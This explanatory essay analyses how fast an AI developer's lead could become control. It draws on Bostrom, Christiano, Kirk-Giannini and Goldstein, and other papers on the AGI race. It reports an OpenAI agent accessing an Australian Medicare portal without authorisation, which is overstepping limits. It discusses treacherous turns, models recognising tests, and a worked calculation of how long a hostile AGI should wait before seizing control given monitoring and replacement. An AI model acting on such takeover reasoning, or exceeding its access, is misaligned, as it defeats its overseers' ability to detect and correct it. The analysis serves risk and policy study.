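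The second case took much longer to discover. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public medical spending accessed a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, when it reviewed old records because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The government's systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI's review found no evidence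 that the agent had seen any patient's records.

OpenAI noticed nothing for about eight of those 12 weeks, then spent nearly four more investigating. It said it had wanted to give a full account and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring would shorten the time to detection, and a rule requiring prompt notice would shorten the delay between detection and disclosure.

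These two cases involve only one company, which says it has since improved its monitoring, and neither system was trying to take control of anything important. A system that was trying to do so might hide its activity better, but people would also respond more urgently once they noticed. For now, the two cases suggest that a developer may need anywhere from under two weeks to about two months just to learn what its agents have done. A model's median stay at the top of Epoch's index falls within that range, so a rival could overtake a developer before the developer learned that its own system had misbehaved.

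### How speed could turn a lead into control

Bostrom argues that whether a project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on both the length of its lead and the speed of progress. In KatjaGrace's summary of the argument, leading projects in several historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which is usually too little for one project to dominate everyone else. But if AI systems begin to improve very quickly, a project just behind the leader may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, even though it will get there soon afterwards.

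Suppose both projects follow the same path and their ability doubles at regular intervals. Then:

leader's advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage with a 7-week lead | Advantage with a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| One month | 3 times | 16 times |
| One week | 128 times | over 100,000 times |

Bostrom expects a sufficiently large advantage to lead to a *singleton*, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. He thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use its advantage to form one, partly because people are more averse to risk.

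The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives the opposing view in a guest contribution to the notes. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by keeping them. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about 13 doublings, or one every 3.7 days during a seven-week lead. Even a four-month lead would require a doubling every nine days. The largest developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need fewer doublings, though still many.

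One commenter on the notes objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole world, because controlling the main armies might be enough, and it could steal resources instead of making them. Christiano answered that theft works only for a project that is better at it than everyone else, and that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. He accepted that a sudden change in which resources matter could make a small company dominant, but thought this unlikely.

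KatjaGrace argues that until a project's own AI does most of the work of improving it, most of the project's progress comes from ideas and tools made elsewhere, which its rivals can use too. The project's lead would probably start to widen only after that point.

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one project could become dominant even if progress is gradual. The common view is that gradual progress rules this out because no project can produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, trade and theft spread new technology, and weaker powers unite against the leader. But gradual progress can still be fast. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, a seven-week lead would be worth about 16 months of progress at today's rate, and a four-month lead would be worth more than three years. Such a lead would be a serious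 advantage in a war, but probably not a decisive one against a well-armed state.

The knowledge gap weakens Bostrom's argument in a different way. A leader 128 times better at research would not learn 128 times sooner whether a new weapon works or how a foreign government reacts to a threat. To turn its advantage into control, the leader would have to learn such things before its rivals caught up.

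### When does a gap help the defender?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, a draft paper by two philosophers, offer a simple model of this race between AGIs. They assume that the first AGI seeks power and attacks every potential rival as soon as it can. It prevails if:

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second AGI's development is behind the first's, much like the lead between two developers. Attack time and defence time are how long each AGI needs to prepare and act once it is capable enough. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the first AGI is almost certain to prevail. With a lag of 15 days, an attack of 30 and a defence of 3, its chance is about 0.3 per cent. (The paper gives these numbers without a unit, and days seem the natural reading.)

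The time an AGI takes to become capable cancels out in the model because both systems have to go through the same process. The time needed to close a knowledge gap could cancel out for the same reason. Suppose the first AGI needs 40 weeks to learn what it must know and 6 to attack, while the second is 7 weeks behind and needs 40 weeks to learn and 4 to defend. The first can attack after 46 weeks, but the second can't defend itself until week 51. The long gap doesn't help the second AGI catch up because it has just as much to learn.

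If the second AGI needed only 10 weeks of learning to defend itself, it would be ready in week 21. This seems more realistic, since an AGI defending a company or a country can ask people who already know it well, while an attacker has to learn about its victim from outside. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when neither side has invested much. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, and a defender who has repaired just one has probably repaired a different one. With enough investment, the defender can repair most weaknesses and gain the advantage.

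They also think people would be safer with several AGIs than with one. If one AGI in ten shared human values, a single winner would have a 90 per cent chance of not sharing them, but in a large population about a tenth of the AGIs would be on people's side. Those AGIs might be able to protect people as part of a coalition, but people could be among the casualties if the AGIs fought a long war.

### Would people make use of the time?

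The time people have to respond starts when the AGI does something noticeably wrong, not when developers switch it on, so a long gap may give them less time to intervene than it seems.

Suppose the gap is one year and the response time is 12 days. If the system does something suspicious in the first month, people have most of a year left to stop it. But if it works reliably throughout the year, then starts a plan that takes one week, people will be five days too late. Bostrom calls such a change from cooperation to attack a "treacherous turn". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) includes a takeover of this kind among the ways researchers think people could lose control.

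A system that cooperated for a year would learn far more than one that hid, because its owners would keep giving it work and access to their files. Developers couldn't safely treat its good behaviour as proof of good intentions, since models already recognise many of the tests designed to catch misbehaviour. Almost everyone involved would also have commercial reasons to keep using it.

But people would also learn about the system during the gap. OpenAI found the Australian case only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its records, and Anthropic found three more incidents when it searched for similar cases. So the gap is most useful if the system makes mistakes early and its owners investigate them. A system with enough self-control to avoid visible mistakes for a year would give them much less to investigate.

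Behaving well throughout the gap might also change the system's prospects. Some critics of takeover scenarios argue that even a very powerful AI would do better to work and trade within the law, because war destroys resources and may end in defeat. The usual reply is that an AI that expected a newer model to replace it soon might not have time to benefit from doing so.

### How long would it pay to wait?

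An AGI that intended to seize control would have to choose between acting early with poor knowledge and waiting while its overseers or rivals might end its chances. Suppose its chance of success is 60 per cent if it acts now and 90 per cent after it has learned more. Each month of waiting carries a 5 per cent risk that somebody stops or overtakes it. Waiting t months pays if:

0.90 × 0.95^t > 0.60

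t < ln(0.60 / 0.90) / ln(0.95) ≈ 7.9 months

Waiting is therefore better if the AGI can learn what it needs within just under eight months. If learning takes six months, its overall chance is 0.90 × 0.95⁶, or about 66 per cent, which is slightly better than acting at once. If learning takes a year, the chance falls to about 49 per cent.

The answer is very sensitive to the monthly risk.

| Monthly risk of being stopped or overtaken | Longest wait that pays |
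|---|---|
| 2% | 20 months |
| 5% | 7.9 months |
| 10% | 3.8 months |
| 35% | 4 weeks |

The last row assumes that half of all AGIs are overtaken within seven weeks, as on Epoch's index, and that an overtaken AGI always loses any chance to act. This is too pessimistic about the AGI's chances, because a system in second place may still be able to act, but it shows how much pressure close competition could create.

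Replacing models often and monitoring them closely would therefore make a hostile AGI less likely to wait. It might act sooner, when it knew less and was more likely to fail. With a 10 per cent monthly risk and six months of learning ahead of it, the AGI in the example would do better to act at once, and would fail 40 per cent of the time. Whether people should prefer an early attempt depends on how much damage it would do if it failed, though the failure would at least warn them about other systems of the same kind.

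The calculation also assumes that the AGI knows these probabilities. It would have to estimate its own chance of success and guess how closely people were watching, and it might be badly wrong about both. An AGI that could get much of what it wanted by cooperating might consider a 66 per cent chance too low.

### An AGI with human allies

States and companies already have much terrain knowledge, so an AGI working for one of them would have a shorter gap than one acting alone. It could also place orders and hire people openly, while an AGI acting alone would have to do much of this in secret.

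If an AGI acts before others can respond, people may well be directing it. In that case, monitoring by its developer might not help, because the developer might be giving the orders. Courts, parliaments, journalists or foreign governments would then have to notice and intervene, and they generally know less about the system and work more slowly.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this danger exists even in a democracy that keeps its AI fully under control. Whoever controlled a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also have unprecedented power at home, probably more than the usual checks and balances could contain. A race would make this worse because the government would have to work quickly and in secret, giving the public little chance to object.

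A state's officials, however, know their own roads, laws and politicians much better than those of a hostile country. Human allies would therefore shorten the gap most for seizing power in their own country or defending it against an attack, and least for conquering a distant rival. They can also refuse to help, leak information or take weeks to sign a document.

### Would the first state to build AGI dominate the rest?

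"Dominance doctrine" is Amadori and colleagues' name for the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones.

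The argument is that AI systems take over AI research, so the leader's advantage grows by itself. The leader then uses its systems to develop new weapons, such as huge coordinated swarms of drones, and new defences against missiles. These weapons and defences let it disarm its opponents while suffering little harm itself, even if they have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the leader to offer its rivals a deal once they see that they have lost, including a promise not to interfere in their affairs.

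If AI research speeds up enough, the first step is plausible, but a similar prediction about companies has not come true so far. In a pitch to investors that Amadori and colleagues cite, Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Models still rarely stay at the top of Epoch's index for long, though this could change once AI systems do most of the research.

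The other two steps need much more terrain knowledge, and critics concentrate on them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that there may be no level of AI that defeats every lower level. A state with AI at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the leader would need a large lead, which may be hard to build if following takes fewer resources than leading. They grant that rapid gains in software could still produce a large lead.

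According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive military advantage would require an extremely sudden increase in military capability and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. If the increase were gradual, other states could build their own systems or interfere. A long knowledge gap would tend to make the increase gradual, because the leader would have to build and test its weapons while its rivals' AI kept improving.

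*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), an article for Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, explains why even a perfect strategist would struggle against prepared defences. Opponents avoid being predictable, so any strategy sometimes loses. Germany outwitted an equal opponent when it conquered France in 1940, but its plan was a gamble. If the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but it could not remove the risk of losing.

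Speed has limits too. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and no weapon remains dominant for long. An army fighting at AGI speed would lose equipment quickly, so factory output would limit how fast it could advance. Weisiger adds that winning battles does not guarantee control of a country. The United States defeated the armies of Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted.

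Weisiger thinks an AGI would have its best chance in cyberattacks, but no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks. That is probably too confident, since malware has reached isolated networks before, including those of an Iranian nuclear plant. His general argument is strongest for competent opponents who have had time to prepare. He acknowledges that unprepared armies already lose badly to modern ones, and that AI would make that difference larger.

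Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear state. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep several ways of delivering them, and the attacker can't rehearse the real operation. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

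This is a strong argument against a planned first strike by a cautious state, but a weaker one against a reckless AGI or an attack that works through the defender's own officials. Fearon himself worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, or undermine societies from within.

### Is it worth racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first describe how supporters of a race see the choice. Two states can each race or hold back. The numbers indicate how good each outcome is for the state making the choice, and only their order matters.

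| Choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better whatever the other state does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the 2 to a 1 because a race would raise the chances of nuclear war, misuse and AI systems that nobody controls. It would also leave less time for safety research and new laws. But this change alone doesn't alter the choice, because 1 is still better than the 0 a state gets if it holds back while the other races.

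The choice does change if winning alone is worth less than supporters think. Suppose the winner gains no decisive advantage and takes large risks, so that the 4 becomes a 2. If q is the chance that the other state holds back:

- Average result of holding back: 3q
- Average result of racing: 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q

Holding back is then better if q is more than one-half. Each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other, and would race only out of fear. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as this kind of "trust dilemma" and conclude that states could avoid it if they could check one another's compliance.

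They expect checking to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI, since civilian and military systems are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to see so much that states would fear exposing their secrets. Instead, they suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks.

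Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks it might be, if the race were also more open, because she considers the long, uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous, when states may misjudge one another. Miles Brundage thinks competition makes developers neglect safety and security. If the knowledge gap were long, the uncertainty that worries Kreps would continue after somebody built an AGI. Rivals might know that the AGI existed, but both they and its owners might not know what it could do.

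### Theft, sabotage and seizure

The leader could also lose its lead if someone stole its AI model. A model is a set of files, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies could not currently stop a powerful state from stealing them. On a common scale of five security levels, companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, but only level five would protect them against such a state's highest-priority operations. Reaching level four or five would probably take more than a few months.

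Stealing the model could reduce a seven-week lead to almost nothing, though the thief would still need powerful computers and people who could run it. If the stolen files included the notes the AGI had made at work, the thief would also gain much of its terrain knowledge. If the thief were a state, it would add what its ministries and army knew, so its gap could be shorter than that of the company that built the AGI.

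A state that could not steal the model might try to destroy it. Sabotage or a missile strike could stop work at a data centre almost at once. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack if it otherwise expected to lose its nuclear deterrent. They assume the rival would have to attack before the superintelligence existed. If the system still had much to learn once it was built, the rival would have longer to act, and the owner would have a strong reason to hide how much the system had learned.

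Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe an AGI can do, so a rival's false belief about the danger could start a war. A state can try to prevent an attack by protecting its facilities, threatening retaliation or offering to share the technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not be able to prove who did it.

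A company's own government may be the most likely to take control, since it can use the law as well as force. Bostrom expected powerful states to monitor AI projects, or take them over, if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. A commenter on KatjaGrace's notes adds that nationalising the leading project would be easier than banning all projects, because small secret ones are much harder to find. Christiano thinks a dominant company would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize everyone else's.

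But a government can seize a project only if it recognises the project's importance in time. Bostrom warned that officials might not notice what was happening, partly because companies and academics might resist the idea that their research was dangerous. Even a direct warning doesn't guarantee a quick response. In the Medicare case, according to Bot Mutiny, the Australian agency read OpenAI's email on 11 September, told the country's cybersecurity authorities four days later, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.
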